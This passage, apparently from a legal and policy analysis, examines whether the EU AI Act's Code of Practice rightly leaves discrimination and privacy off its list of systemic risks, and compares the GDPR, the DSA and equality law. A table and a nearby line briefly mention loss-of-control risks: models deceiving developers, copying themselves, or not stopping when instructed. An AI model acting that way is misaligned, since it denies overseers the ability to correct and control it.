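Several members of the European Parliament protested when the final text appeared. They included Axel Voss, Michael McNamara, Sergey Lagodinsky, Kim van Sparrentak and Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute removals of provisions on public transparency, and that the rules on assessing and mitigating risk had been weakened. In a letter that Voss posted online, they asked how the Commission could consider due process safeguarded "if the European Parliament was not consulted on such significant changes". They wrote that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft.

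The complaint was not specifically about the four risks, although Voss also said that the Code narrowed the scope of the Act. Benifei told IAPP that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights in the final draft, and that model providers had "obtained important concessions". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, still found the Code too prescriptive.

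Comparing the March and July texts supports the complaint that the rules became weaker. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required companies to describe their planned safeguards for each risk tier "to the greatest level of detail possible" given the state of the science. The final text requires only a "high-level description". The third draft also required at least one tier at which the risk would be unacceptable, but the final text requires only at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Companies therefore no longer have to define in advance the tier at which risk becomes unacceptable.

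In the preambles to the second and third drafts, signatories also recognised that a gap in the Code "does not absolve" them from their responsibility to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The recitals of the final chapter contain no equivalent statement. Removing it probably has little legal effect, since Article 55 applies regardless, but a company that reads only the Code has one less reminder that the Act may require more.

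The two published texts don't show whether these changes came at the last minute, because the four months of work between them are unpublished. Part of the retreat on public transparency certainly came earlier, in the third draft. The second draft required companies to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions, but the third required this only where publication was necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

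## What the law means by a "systemic" risk

The drafters removed discrimination from the compulsory list partly to focus the list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, a phrase from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. If they read that definition correctly, the Act never required companies to assess most forms of discrimination, and a code that explains the Act could hardly add that duty. But every provider of an advanced model already has a duty that the Code only partly describes if the drafters' reading is too narrow.

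### The definition, clause by clause

The Code's three essential characteristics of a systemic risk come from Article 3(65). The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale across the value chain. In the European Commission's online text, the market impact must result from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

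Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The standard will therefore change as models improve, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model that ranked among the best in 2025 could fall below the standard by 2027 only because competitors had overtaken it. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem", since the model may still have the same users and do the same harm.

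The same problem affects individual risks. Suppose that in 2025 only the most advanced models can guide an amateur through a certain kind of cyber attack, and that two years later dozens of cheap models can too. On a strict reading, the risk would no longer be specific to the most advanced models, even though it had become more common.

The definition names fundamental rights, as critics of the Code often point out, but only in the condition about market impact. The word "or" in that condition joins reach and harm to rights, health and so on as alternative ways a risk can affect the market, so a harm to fundamental rights must also meet the separate condition of being specific to high-impact capabilities.

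It is also unclear what counts as an impact on the market. A purely economic reading would fit the Act's legal basis, which is the EU's power to harmonise its internal market. But it could exclude a campaign that swung a national election but did little measurable damage to trade, which would be an odd result. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading that includes the legal order governing the market, with fundamental rights as part of it. The definition gives this reading some support because it treats harm to rights as a possible cause of market impact. They concede that this is not conclusive, since the definition still requires an impact on the market.

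The condition about spreading along the value chain fits discrimination, as in the recruitment example, better than it fits a terrorist attack. If someone gets help directly from a chatbot and then releases a pathogen, the harm has not spread through a chain of products. The condition makes sense for weapons only if it refers to the spread of the danger rather than the damage, since every product built on the model might give the same help.

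### Three other uses of the word

People who argue about the Code sometimes use "systemic" in a sense borrowed from another field. The oldest of these senses comes from finance, where EU law defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. In the typical case, known as contagion, one bank fails, the banks that lent to it make losses, and some of them fail too. The connections between the banks make the risk systemic. Hacker and colleagues object that the AI Act instead ties systemic risk to the capabilities of single models, which runs against decades of research on finance. By the financial standard, ten mediocre models that all make the same mistake could be a greater systemic risk than one highly capable model.

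The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks but does not define the term. Instead, it lists four groups of harm: illegal content; damage to fundamental rights, explicitly including non-discrimination; damage to elections and public security; and harm to public health, minors and well-being. The rules apply once a service has 45 million monthly users in the EU, and nobody has to show that a harm depends on advanced technology. Hacker and colleagues think this law identifies systemic risks better than the AI Act does.

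The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, uses "systemic" differently from the Code. The report applies the word to the effects of using AI widely across society, such as changes to work and a loss of human autonomy. It classes weapons and cyber attacks as misuse, so two of the Code's four systemic risks are not systemic in the report's sense.

This difference weakens CDT's objection that the Code's third draft departed from an international consensus. CDT based the objection on the 2025 edition of the same report, which it said recognised privacy and environmental risks as systemic. But a harm can be systemic in the report's sense without meeting the definition in Article 3(65). CDT's comparison still has some force because Article 56 requires a code to take international approaches into account, but it is more relevant to what the Code should cover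 than to what the Act's definition means.

### The argument for leaving discrimination out

The narrow reading of Article 3(65) is easiest to judge as a short argument:

1. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.
2. Discrimination and loss of privacy also occur with weaker models.
3. Discrimination and loss of privacy are therefore not systemic risks.

CDT saw this kind of reasoning in the third draft, which it said required "a cause-and-effect relationship" between advanced capabilities and harm. The experts who led the drafting came close to the same reasoning in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. They asked the Commission to limit the duties to frontier-specific risks and called the link to frontier capabilities the "core component" of the Act's definition.

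Their immediate concern was how many companies the rules would cover. They had written the chapter for only a few providers, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the Act's compute threshold within a few years. The concern was reasonable. In April 2026, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

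A higher threshold would reduce the number of companies covered without changing which risks the remaining ones must assess. Limiting the duties to frontier-specific risks would go further by shortening the list of risks even for companies such as OpenAI and Google, whose best models would qualify under any plausible threshold.

The European Commission's guidelines are closer to the narrow reading. They describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models, and they let a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk because it lacks high-impact capabilities. That argument works only if systemic risks cannot exist without such capabilities. This does not necessarily exclude risks that weaker models also pose, since an advanced model might make them much worse. The guidelines do not discuss that case.

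### Recitals, reach and the legislators' letter

Other parts of the Act don't fit the narrow reading well. The recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs before the articles, mention both of the harms that this reading excludes. The European Commission's text of *Recital 110* lists concerns from "international approaches", including CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and self-replicating models. It also lists "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies", and harm to privacy that threatens democratic values and human rights. This is awkward for the Code, because its Appendix 1.4 bases the four specified risks partly on the same recital.

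A defender of the narrow reading could reply that a recital helps courts to interpret an article but cannot override it, and that Recital 110 says only that models "could" pose such risks. Discrimination might then be a systemic risk only where it meets the definition. This is a fair reply, but a defender who makes it can no longer claim that discrimination is never systemic.

Recital 110 also states that systemic risks increase with "model capabilities and model reach". CDT bases its main argument on this, and expects a model that underlies many applications to amplify existing harms through scale, whether or not its abilities are new. A fault that harms one user in a thousand harms ten people if the model has 10,000 users, and 100,000 people if it has 100 million.

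CDT's argument faces a difficulty because Article 3(65) already covers reach in its condition about market impact. If reach alone could also make a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, the opening words of the definition would add nothing. One sentence in the European Commission's text of *Recital 111* contains the same tension. It starts from the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", yet concludes that a model can also qualify through its market impact "due to its reach".

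Designation based on reach is the biggest problem for the narrow reading. According to its FAQ, the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk if either the model's capabilities or its impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Half of Europe's employers might, for example, use an older model, well behind the best, to screen applicants. The Commission could designate that model because of its impact, and the provider would then have to assess and mitigate systemic risks. But the model has no high-impact capabilities, so on the narrow reading it could have no systemic risks to assess.

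Courts are usually reluctant to read a law in a way that leaves one of its provisions without effect. But a test case may not come soon. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in February, in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, that the Commission had given low priority to the criteria for designating models.

The Act's lead negotiators also rejected the narrow reading in their letter of March 2025. The eight signatories included Brando Benifei, who had led for the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states. They insisted that nobody had intended the final political agreement to make assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. In their view, a model comes under the Act's stricter rules if it is capable or widespread enough, and its provider must then assess every systemic risk, including those to fundamental rights, without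 a further test of severity. They accused the code's drafters of confusing the criteria for selecting models with the risks those models pose.

The distinction makes sense as policy, and Hacker and colleagues recommend writing it into the Act, but it is less convincing as a reading of the present text. The letter quotes the definition's list of protected interests but not its opening words, which apply "specific" to the risk, not the model. Courts also tend to give more weight to a law's wording, context and purpose than to what legislators say about it afterwards. The letter shows that negotiators from four political groups understood the agreement differently from the drafters, but it cannot change the text they adopted.

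CDT has a stronger argument based on the duty to report serious incidents, which the Act defines to include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. It would be strange to require a provider to report large-scale discrimination after it happens but not to look for it beforehand. It would not be absurd, though, because reporting a known incident takes far less work than searching for an unknown one.

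### New kinds of harm or higher levels of danger

Most of the dispute comes down to the word "specific". Hacker and colleagues distinguish three possible meanings:

- The kind of harm must be new with the most advanced models.
- The level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models.
- The risk must arise from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if weaker models have them too.

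The last meaning would cover almost every risk, including discrimination, because writing text would count as a relevant capability. Hacker and colleagues would welcome that result but doubt that the Act's wording allows it. The Act measures high-impact capabilities by computing power and test results, which would make little sense if generating ordinary text were enough to qualify.

They conclude that the level of risk is what matters. This fits the Act's general definition of risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, which makes risk a matter of degree. It also fits the statement in Recital 110 that systemic risks increase with capabilities.

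If they are right, the narrow argument is incomplete. Weaker models do discriminate, so discrimination is not a new kind of harm, but advanced models might still make it significantly worse, which is what the definition would require. A provider would have to look at evidence to find out. The test can also exclude serious harms, because a risk that is equally high in old and new models would not qualify.

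Some privacy risks probably pass this test. Models repeating phone numbers from their training data is an old problem, but a model that can search the web and work out someone's home address from scattered clues is more dangerous because it is more capable.

False information is a harder case. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found invented content in 40% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 29% for the more advanced GPT-4. The drop suggests the risk is lower in better models, unless people are so much more likely to believe and act on the remaining errors that the total harm rises.

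Environmental damage does qualify in their view, because advanced models consume disproportionate amounts of electricity and water. This is doubtful, since the damage comes from the computing used to train and run a model and is hard to call specific to any of the model's capabilities.

### Whether more capable models are more biased

CDT argued that discrimination can also depend on advanced capabilities. As evidence, it cited *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), an early version of a study that Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) published in *Nature* as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. The researchers compared what language models associated with African Americans when a prompt stated race openly and when it implied race only through the dialect African American English.

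The models gave comparatively positive portrayals when the prompt mentioned race, but negative judgements when the dialect was the only cue. In their summary in *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) note that this gap was especially wide in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were among the newer models in the study. CDT stressed that larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against it.

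This is the right kind of evidence for Article 3(65) because it compares models of different ability. If a model has to understand a dialect well before it can disfavour the people who use it, the harm depends on capability. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also trained with human feedback, which may have taught them to avoid open prejudice without removing the hidden kind. Part of the gap may come from this training rather than from capability. A result about GPT-4 also cannot show what is specific to the most advanced models of 2026.

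Other experiments that Haq and Saldías review support the same conclusion. GPT-4 showed little or no bias on standard tests with explicit questions about stereotypes. On tests of implicit bias, larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus tended to do worse than small ones such as Alpaca 7B, and bias was most severe on race. A provider that relied only on the standard tests could wrongly conclude that its more capable models were fairer.

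Two 2026 studies confirm that dialect still affects models, though in different ways. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally and Smerdon (2026) gave models tweets with the same intent in Standard American English and African American English, and measured which stereotypical traits the models associated with each. The bias was stronger when a model saw both versions together, which is closer to how a recruiter compares applicants. Extra training reduced the average disparity for some traits when the model judged tweets one at a time, but the improvement did not consistently carry over to side-by-side comparisons.

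Haq and Saldías collected more than 24,000 responses from two small open models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B, to 2,219 prompts from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions the user said he was Black, Singaporean or white, while in others only the dialect of the instruction hinted at his background.

The models refused more often when the user said he was Black. When he used dialect instead, refusals fell almost to zero, and the answers were slightly closer to the original Wikipedia text. Those answers were also more negative in tone, especially on politics and religion. The dialect was artificial, and the experiment measured how a model answers a user, not how it judges an applicant, so the result does not contradict the 2024 study. It shows that a model can treat the same group better in one respect and worse in another, which makes a single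 measure of discrimination unreliable.

Neither Gemma nor Qwen at this size is close to the frontier, so the experiment cannot show whether the most advanced models are more biased. A provider could find out by running the same test on its newest model and several weaker ones. But the Code requires testing only after a provider has identified a risk as systemic, so the provider can rule out discrimination as a systemic risk without making this comparison, which would give the best evidence.

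### The four specified risks under the same test

Applied consistently, the narrow argument would exclude much of the Code's list, because weaker models could already explain some chemistry, write simple malicious programs and produce propaganda. The table uses both the stricter test, which requires a new kind of harm, and the comparison of levels that Hacker and colleagues favour.

| Risk | New kind of harm with the most advanced models? | Significantly higher risk in the most advanced models? |
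|---|---|---|
| CBRN | No | Yes, if they give attackers much more help |
| Cyber offence | No | Yes, if they enable attacks that weaker models cannot |
| Loss of control | Largely | Yes, because deceiving developers or self-copying takes skill |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Only if they persuade or target people much better |
| Discrimination | No | Mixed evidence |
| Loss of privacy | No | Plausible where a model can search and combine information |

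Loss of control is the risk that can most plausibly be called new, though not in every form. The Code's definition could also cover a weak model that does not stop when instructed to.

Manipulation is the least certain of the four. Someone can flood social media with false stories using a cheap model, and the campaign's success may depend more on money and fake accounts than on the quality of the text. The Code's emphasis on long conversations and hidden influence strengthens the case for manipulation, because a better model could plausibly do more damage there. Manipulation can pass the test, but only if advanced models are much more persuasive.

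The drafters could similarly have limited discrimination to hidden bias that grows with a model's ability to infer someone's background, or to bias in decisions that people hand over to a model only because it is so capable. The Act's definition is a good reason to keep crude and familiar forms of bias off a list of frontier risks, but it does not explain why the list includes manipulation and no form of discrimination.

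### What a court would have to decide

Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Court seems unlikely to rule on systemic risk soon. In May 2026, *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) identified two cases before the Court that invoked the Act's substantive provisions, and both concerned Article 86, the right to an explanation of certain decisions. The question could reach the Court if the Commission fined a provider for ignoring discrimination and the provider appealed. If the Commission never brings such a case, the provider's own reading will usually prevail.

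The text supports an intermediate reading, which compares a model's risks with those of weaker models, better than it supports either side's reading. If "specific" meant "found only in the most advanced models", Recital 110 would make little sense and most of the four specified risks would not qualify as systemic. If every large-scale harm counted once a model came under the rules, the opening words of Article 3(65) would be superfluous. Under the intermediate reading, a provider has to assess discrimination when its model makes that harm significantly more likely or more severe than weaker models do. This reading would still fit poorly with models that the Commission designates for their impact alone, and the Court might have to treat them as a special case.

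The Court would also have to say which weaker models to use for comparison. If it chose last year's best model, hardly any risk might look significantly higher, and even the danger from weapons might not qualify. Nearly every risk that grows with capability would qualify if it chose a model from five years ago.

It is also unclear whether the number of people affected counts towards severity. If people use a model more because it is more capable, its wider reach is partly a result of its capabilities. Counting that reach would make discrimination qualify much more easily as a systemic risk. If the Court compared only the harm per use, a provider could point to the progress companies have made against open bias to argue that discrimination does not qualify.

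The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model from the stricter rules, because in its view a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to control. If the Court applied the same principle to individual risks, a provider could not dismiss the risk of discrimination on the grounds that it had trained its model to avoid prejudiced statements. It would have to consider how the model behaves without that training, and whether the training had removed the prejudice or only made it harder to see.

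## Whether downstream companies and other laws cover the omitted risks

Even if discrimination can be a systemic risk under the Act, there may be good reasons to leave it to somebody other than the model's provider. Supporters of the short list argue that harms to people's rights depend on how a company uses a model, so the company that builds or uses the product should look for them. They also argue that other rules cover these risks. In a passage of the third draft that CDT quotes, the drafters wrote that the risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the Act's rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA).

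Relying on downstream companies to cover the omitted risks makes sense only if some law requires those companies to look for them.

### Why the use of a model matters

A model that associates a dialect with low-paid work does little harm when it summarises a repair manual, but it can keep people from getting jobs when it ranks applicants. The company that builds the recruitment tool knows which documents the model reads and what instructions it gets. The employer knows what the job requires and whether a recruiter checks the ranking. The model's provider usually knows none of this and would have to guess these details for thousands of possible uses.

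Context also affects whether unequal treatment is unlawful. An employer may be able to justify ranking non-native speakers lower for a German-language editing job, but probably not for a warehouse job. Testers who examine only the model cannot distinguish these cases.

Hugging Face raised a related concern about the first draft, warning that some well-evidenced risks could be "inappropriately handled by an entirely model-level context-agnostic approach". In the same passage, it complained that these risks might receive too few resources, so it was not asking the drafters to drop them.

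The argument that downstream companies and other laws cover the omitted risks is most convincing when those risks are compared with the four specified ones. The specified risks also depend on how a model is used, since a model that can explain how to grow a pathogen causes harm only if someone follows its advice. But a terrorist will not carry out a risk assessment, and there may be no other company between the attacker and the model, so the provider may be the last organisation able to prevent the attack. An employer that uses a model in hiring, by contrast, is easy to identify, and rejected applicants can sue it.

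This explains the short list better than the wording of Article 3(65) does, though not completely. Political parties and advertising agencies are also easy to identify, yet manipulation is on the list. Many people also use a chatbot directly from the model's provider, so when someone asks ChatGPT whether to accept a pay offer, no downstream company can check the answer for bias.

### What downstream companies cannot see or change

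A coalition including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and CDT's European office replied to this argument in the 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society’s urgent warning*, a letter to the Commission about the third draft. They argued that risks to fundamental rights arise partly from how providers pre-train and fine-tune their models. In pre-training, a model learns from huge amounts of text or images, and fine-tuning is the shorter training that then adjusts its behaviour. The provider usually completes both before a software house builds anything on the model.

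Training data is the clearest example of a source of risk that downstream companies often cannot address. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues describe how outside researchers found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a large dataset used to train image models. They could do so only because the dataset was open. Most providers keep their data closed, including many that call their models open source, so often nobody else can find and remove such images, personal data or prejudiced text.

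The builder of a recruitment tool can still do a lot, such as deleting names before the model reads the CVs or submitting pairs of applications to look for unequal treatment. But deleting names does not help if the model reacts to the dialect of a covering letter, as experiments by Hofmann and colleagues suggest it might. And if 20 firms build on the same model, each has to find a fault that the provider could have found once for all of them.

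Side-by-side comparisons by Kondapally and Smerdon showed that a provider's correction may not work in every product. A recruitment firm would therefore need to test its own tool even if the provider had tested the model.

The coalition also cites a list of hazards from MLCommons, an engineering consortium, as proof that providers can identify hazards in general-purpose models. The list shows that a provider can name kinds of harmful output without knowing every product built on its model, but it is weaker evidence that testing the model would predict how a particular recruitment tool treats applicants.

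### What providers have to tell them

Downstream firms can address these risks more easily if they know what the provider has found. According to CDT, the third draft required providers to document how they looked for bias, personal data and illegal images in their training data, but not to share this with downstream providers. Hugging Face complained that the draft also reserved certain test results for the authorities. It argued that downstream firms needed those results to judge where they could safely use a model.

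The Code follows the Act in giving authorities and downstream companies different information. Annex XI, which lists what providers must document for the authorities, includes methods for detecting bias in the data. Annex XII, which lists what downstream providers receive, covers the type and origin of the data and how the provider filtered it, but does not mention bias-detection methods. The Code could have included more than this legal minimum.

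The Act already entitles downstream firms to know about a model's limitations, which arguably include a strong bias. CDT doubts that providers will volunteer such details. But since August 2026 downstream firms have had a dedicated channel for complaining to the AI Office about a model provider, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

The final Code encourages more cooperation with downstream providers. In the recitals by Samwald and colleagues, signatories recognise that this cooperation is important and may include agreements to share information about systemic risks. This is a principle, and it sets no minimum for what signatories must share.

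Article 25(4) of the Act is stricter. A company that supplies a component, such as a general-purpose model, for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's builder on the information, technical access and other help the builder needs to comply with the Act. This could give a recruitment firm much of what it lacks, but the high-risk rules, including this one, do not yet apply.

None of these rights helps much if the provider has decided that discrimination is not a systemic risk and so has never tested for it.

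The coalition argues that the Act requires providers to assess every systemic risk, even if someone else must assess it too. The text supports this. Article 55 makes no exception for risks that a downstream firm could also examine, and Recital 101 gives model providers "a particular role and responsibility along the AI value chain".

Because harm depends on use, it makes sense to divide the work between the provider and the firm that builds the tool. The provider could look for general tendencies, such as prejudice against a dialect, and report them, while the firm tests how they affect applicants. But this doesn't justify excusing the provider altogether, because the firm would then have to find and correct problems in a model whose training it can't inspect or repeat.

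### Banned and high-risk uses under the AI Act

The Act's strictest rules for AI systems are its bans, of which the European Commission counts nine. They cover harmful manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, certain predictions that someone will commit a crime, and the indiscriminate collection of facial images to build recognition databases. They also cover emotion recognition at work and in schools, some uses of biometric data, and, since 2 December 2026, systems that produce sexual images of children or of people who have not consented.

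The bans apply to companies that sell or use such systems. They usually don't apply to a provider that sells access to a general-purpose model, unless it also offers a banned product. They also don't cover ordinary bias. For example, a recruitment tool that ranks minority applicants slightly lower is not social scoring, and it wasn't designed to exploit their vulnerability.

The high-risk rules are much closer to the harms the Code leaves out. They cover software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan, among other uses. The company that builds the system has the main duties, and the organisation that uses it has some. The model's provider has these duties only if it also builds a high-risk system.

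Many products built on an advanced model are not high-risk. CDT points out that the Act classifies the product separately from the model, so few or none of the Act's rules for systems may apply to a product even if its model has systemic risk. A travel assistant that recommends worse hotels to users who write in a certain dialect would probably be such a product.

An employer might also use an ordinary chatbot instead of a specialised tool to rank applicants. Under Article 25, a company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose takes over the duties of the system's provider. This closes the gap in law, but a small company that pastes ten CVs into a chatbot is unlikely to know that it has become responsible for a high-risk AI system.

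Article 9 requires the builder of a high-risk system to identify and reduce risks, explicitly including risks to fundamental rights, but it covers only risks that the builder can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. CDT concludes that the article does not cover risks that come from the model, because redesigning the system will probably leave the model unchanged.

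Article 9 can require a recruitment firm to take design or information measures against bias, even when the bias comes from the model. For example, the firm can hide names, change the instructions, switch to another model, or warn employers not to reject anyone on the ranking alone. If such measures do not work well enough, the remaining bias is outside the firm's duty under Article 9, and the model's provider may never have accepted it as a systemic risk.

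Article 10 requires builders to examine the data they use for possible bias. A recruitment firm that fine-tunes a model on past hiring decisions must check those decisions, which may well reflect old prejudices. But it cannot check the billions of documents the provider trained the model on. CDT notes that Article 10 covers that training data only if the model's provider also counts as the provider of the high-risk system.

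### Who has to assess the effect on fundamental rights

Article 27 requires certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using a high-risk system. They must describe how they will use the system, which groups it may affect and how it could harm them, how people will supervise it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. This resembles the assessment that the Code lacks.

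The duty applies mainly to public bodies and private companies that provide public services. It also covers organisations that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover ordinary private employers. If these made up 4,500 of the 5,000 employers in the hiring example, at most the other 500 would have to assess the tool's effect on applicants' rights.

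Those 500 assessments would also depend on what the employers know. Under Article 27, employers must take account of the instructions and information from the system's builder, who relies on information from the model's provider. If the provider has not checked the model for prejudice against a dialect, a town council that hires 30 people a year is unlikely to discover it.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission published a draft form for these assessments in November 2026, with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. Once the form is final, organisations must use it and send the results to the national authority that supervises them. The duty starts on 2 December 2027. If dozens of public employers reported the same problem with tools built on one model, regulators could see how widespread it was.

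### The postponement of the high-risk rules

When the drafters relied on "other parts of the AI Act" in March 2025, the high-risk rules were due to apply to recruitment tools from 2 August 2026. The amending law of July 2026 delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review, that date applies to stand-alone systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, among other areas. For high-risk systems covered by the EU's product laws, such as those in medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

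The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on the original date, so it can enforce a provider's duty to assess systemic risks. But a firm that builds a recruitment tool has no duty under the high-risk rules to look for bias until December 2027. Job applicants during that 16-month delay have less protection under the Act than the drafters could have expected when they shortened the list.

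Some tools may be exempt for longer. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, mentions a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market. Under Article 111(2), the rules generally apply to such a system only once its design changes significantly, so a recruitment tool launched in November 2027 might stay exempt for years. But replacing the model inside it could well count as a significant change, and firms that build on general-purpose models tend to replace them often.

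The rules also need national authorities to enforce them. According to a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of a single contact point for supervision by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. The AI Office may therefore be ready to question a model's provider well before some countries are ready to inspect a recruitment firm.

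The postponement does not refute the drafters' reasoning, because the rules will eventually apply, but for now that reasoning depends on rules that are not yet in force. A code that companies can revise every few years could have required them to assess discrimination in the meantime.

### Data protection law

The GDPR binds any organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Unlike the high-risk rules, it can apply directly to a model's provider, because training data usually contains information about identifiable people. The provider needs a legal basis for using that data and may use no more of it than necessary. If the processing is likely to endanger people's rights, the provider must carry out a data protection impact assessment. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover, compared with 3% for model providers under the AI Act.

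The authorities use this law against AI companies. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues mention that in early 2025 several of them opened investigations connected to DeepSeek's app and its R1 model. The drafters' claim that other law addresses such risks better is therefore most plausible for privacy.

How the GDPR applies to a model after training is less clear, because a model does not store whole documents but can sometimes repeat parts of them. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, issued an opinion on when a model counts as anonymous. It must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training data, whether by attacking the model or by asking it questions. The GDPR does not apply to a model that meets this test, though it did apply to the training.

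CDT objects that the opinion leaves too much to the provider. Authorities assess each model individually, and the opinion's suggested measures for making a model anonymous are optional and incomplete, so each provider has to work out which of them the law requires. CDT wanted the Code to turn these suggestions into a common standard, which would have made the GDPR easier to enforce. This is a good reply to the drafters, because a code can be useful even where another law already applies.

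The opinion also deals mainly with information a model has memorized, rather than information it can infer from the web. The GDPR applies to a company whose chatbot infers someone's home address, but it was not written for this situation. A person whose address appears in a stranger's chat will probably never know.

The GDPR offers less protection against discrimination. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by automated means. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The same reasoning might apply to a recruitment firm whose rankings employers follow almost automatically. It is unlikely to apply to the provider of the model, which does not decide how the tool ranks anyone. Article 22 also does not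 require the ranking to be fair, and an employer can often avoid it by having a recruiter make a real decision at the end.

The GDPR can even make it harder to find bias. To check whether a model treats ethnic groups equally, a company may need to know people's ethnicity, which is among the data that the GDPR protects most strictly. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the 2026 amendments to the AI Act extended the legal basis for some processing of personal data to detect bias. This makes it easier for companies to test for bias but does not require them to.

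The drafters' list of laws leaves out EU equality law, which deals most directly with biased hiring. It forbids employers to disadvantage applicants because of traits such as ethnicity, sex or age, including through an apparently neutral method like a ranking tool. It has applied for decades, whatever software the employer uses. But it binds the employer, not the model's provider, and a rejected applicant first has to present facts that suggest discrimination. If a biased tool deprives applicants of two interviews a year at each employer, nobody is likely to have such facts.

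### The Digital Services Act after ChatGPT's designation

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines to assess risks to fundamental rights only if they are above its threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. In March 2025, the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that the DSA could cover these risks only if a model's provider ran such a service itself. Google and Meta ran such services, but a company that only offered a chatbot or sold access to a model apparently did not.

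The European Commission has since designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA, which it announced on 31 August 2026 in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) put the number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million, more than three times the threshold for designation.

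Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, thinks it covers the part that retrieves information from the web but not the part that converses. Vermeulen and Lemoine think it might reach further, because the DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and the chat function could be one of those systems. They think the assessment could also extend to the model behind ChatGPT, including its training data.

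The difference matters for the harms that the Code leaves out. Suppose a user has long conversations with ChatGPT about his depression, and the model never searches the web. The DSA would require OpenAI to consider the effect on his mental health under the broader reading, but not under the narrower one. The designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, so the Commission will probably settle the question through how it supervises OpenAI in 2027.

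Unlike the Code, the DSA requires designated services to undergo independent audits and lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine give the example of AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group that is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries harm news sites. A researcher who suspected that ChatGPT's search gave worse answers to some groups could make a similar request without having to convince OpenAI that discrimination is specific to advanced capabilities.

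An early analysis of the first DSA risk reports, cited by CDT, gives some reason to doubt how thorough the companies' assessments will be. It found that platforms concentrated on what their users did and paid too little attention to their own design and algorithms. The same omission would matter for chatbots, because most of their risk comes from the company's design.

The DSA also applies to services rather than the models behind them, so OpenAI's duties for ChatGPT do not extend to a recruitment tool that another firm builds on the same model. A provider that only sells access to its model has no service that the Commission could designate.

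When a service designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA) contains the model, Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that the provider meets the corresponding AI Act duties by following the DSA, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues argue that this can work only if the company assesses the model and the service together, because a platform can spread a model's errors to millions of people. Otherwise, a company could leave discrimination out of its assessment under the Code because the DSA covers it, and then examine only the search function under the DSA.

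Recital 118 also weakens the drafters' more general claim. If a provider could ignore any systemic risk that another law covers, the Act would hardly need a special presumption for models inside very large platforms and search engines. The final Code is worded more carefully on this point than the third draft. In its recitals, signatories recognise that other EU laws complement the chapter, which suggests that those laws add to the Code's duties rather than replace them.

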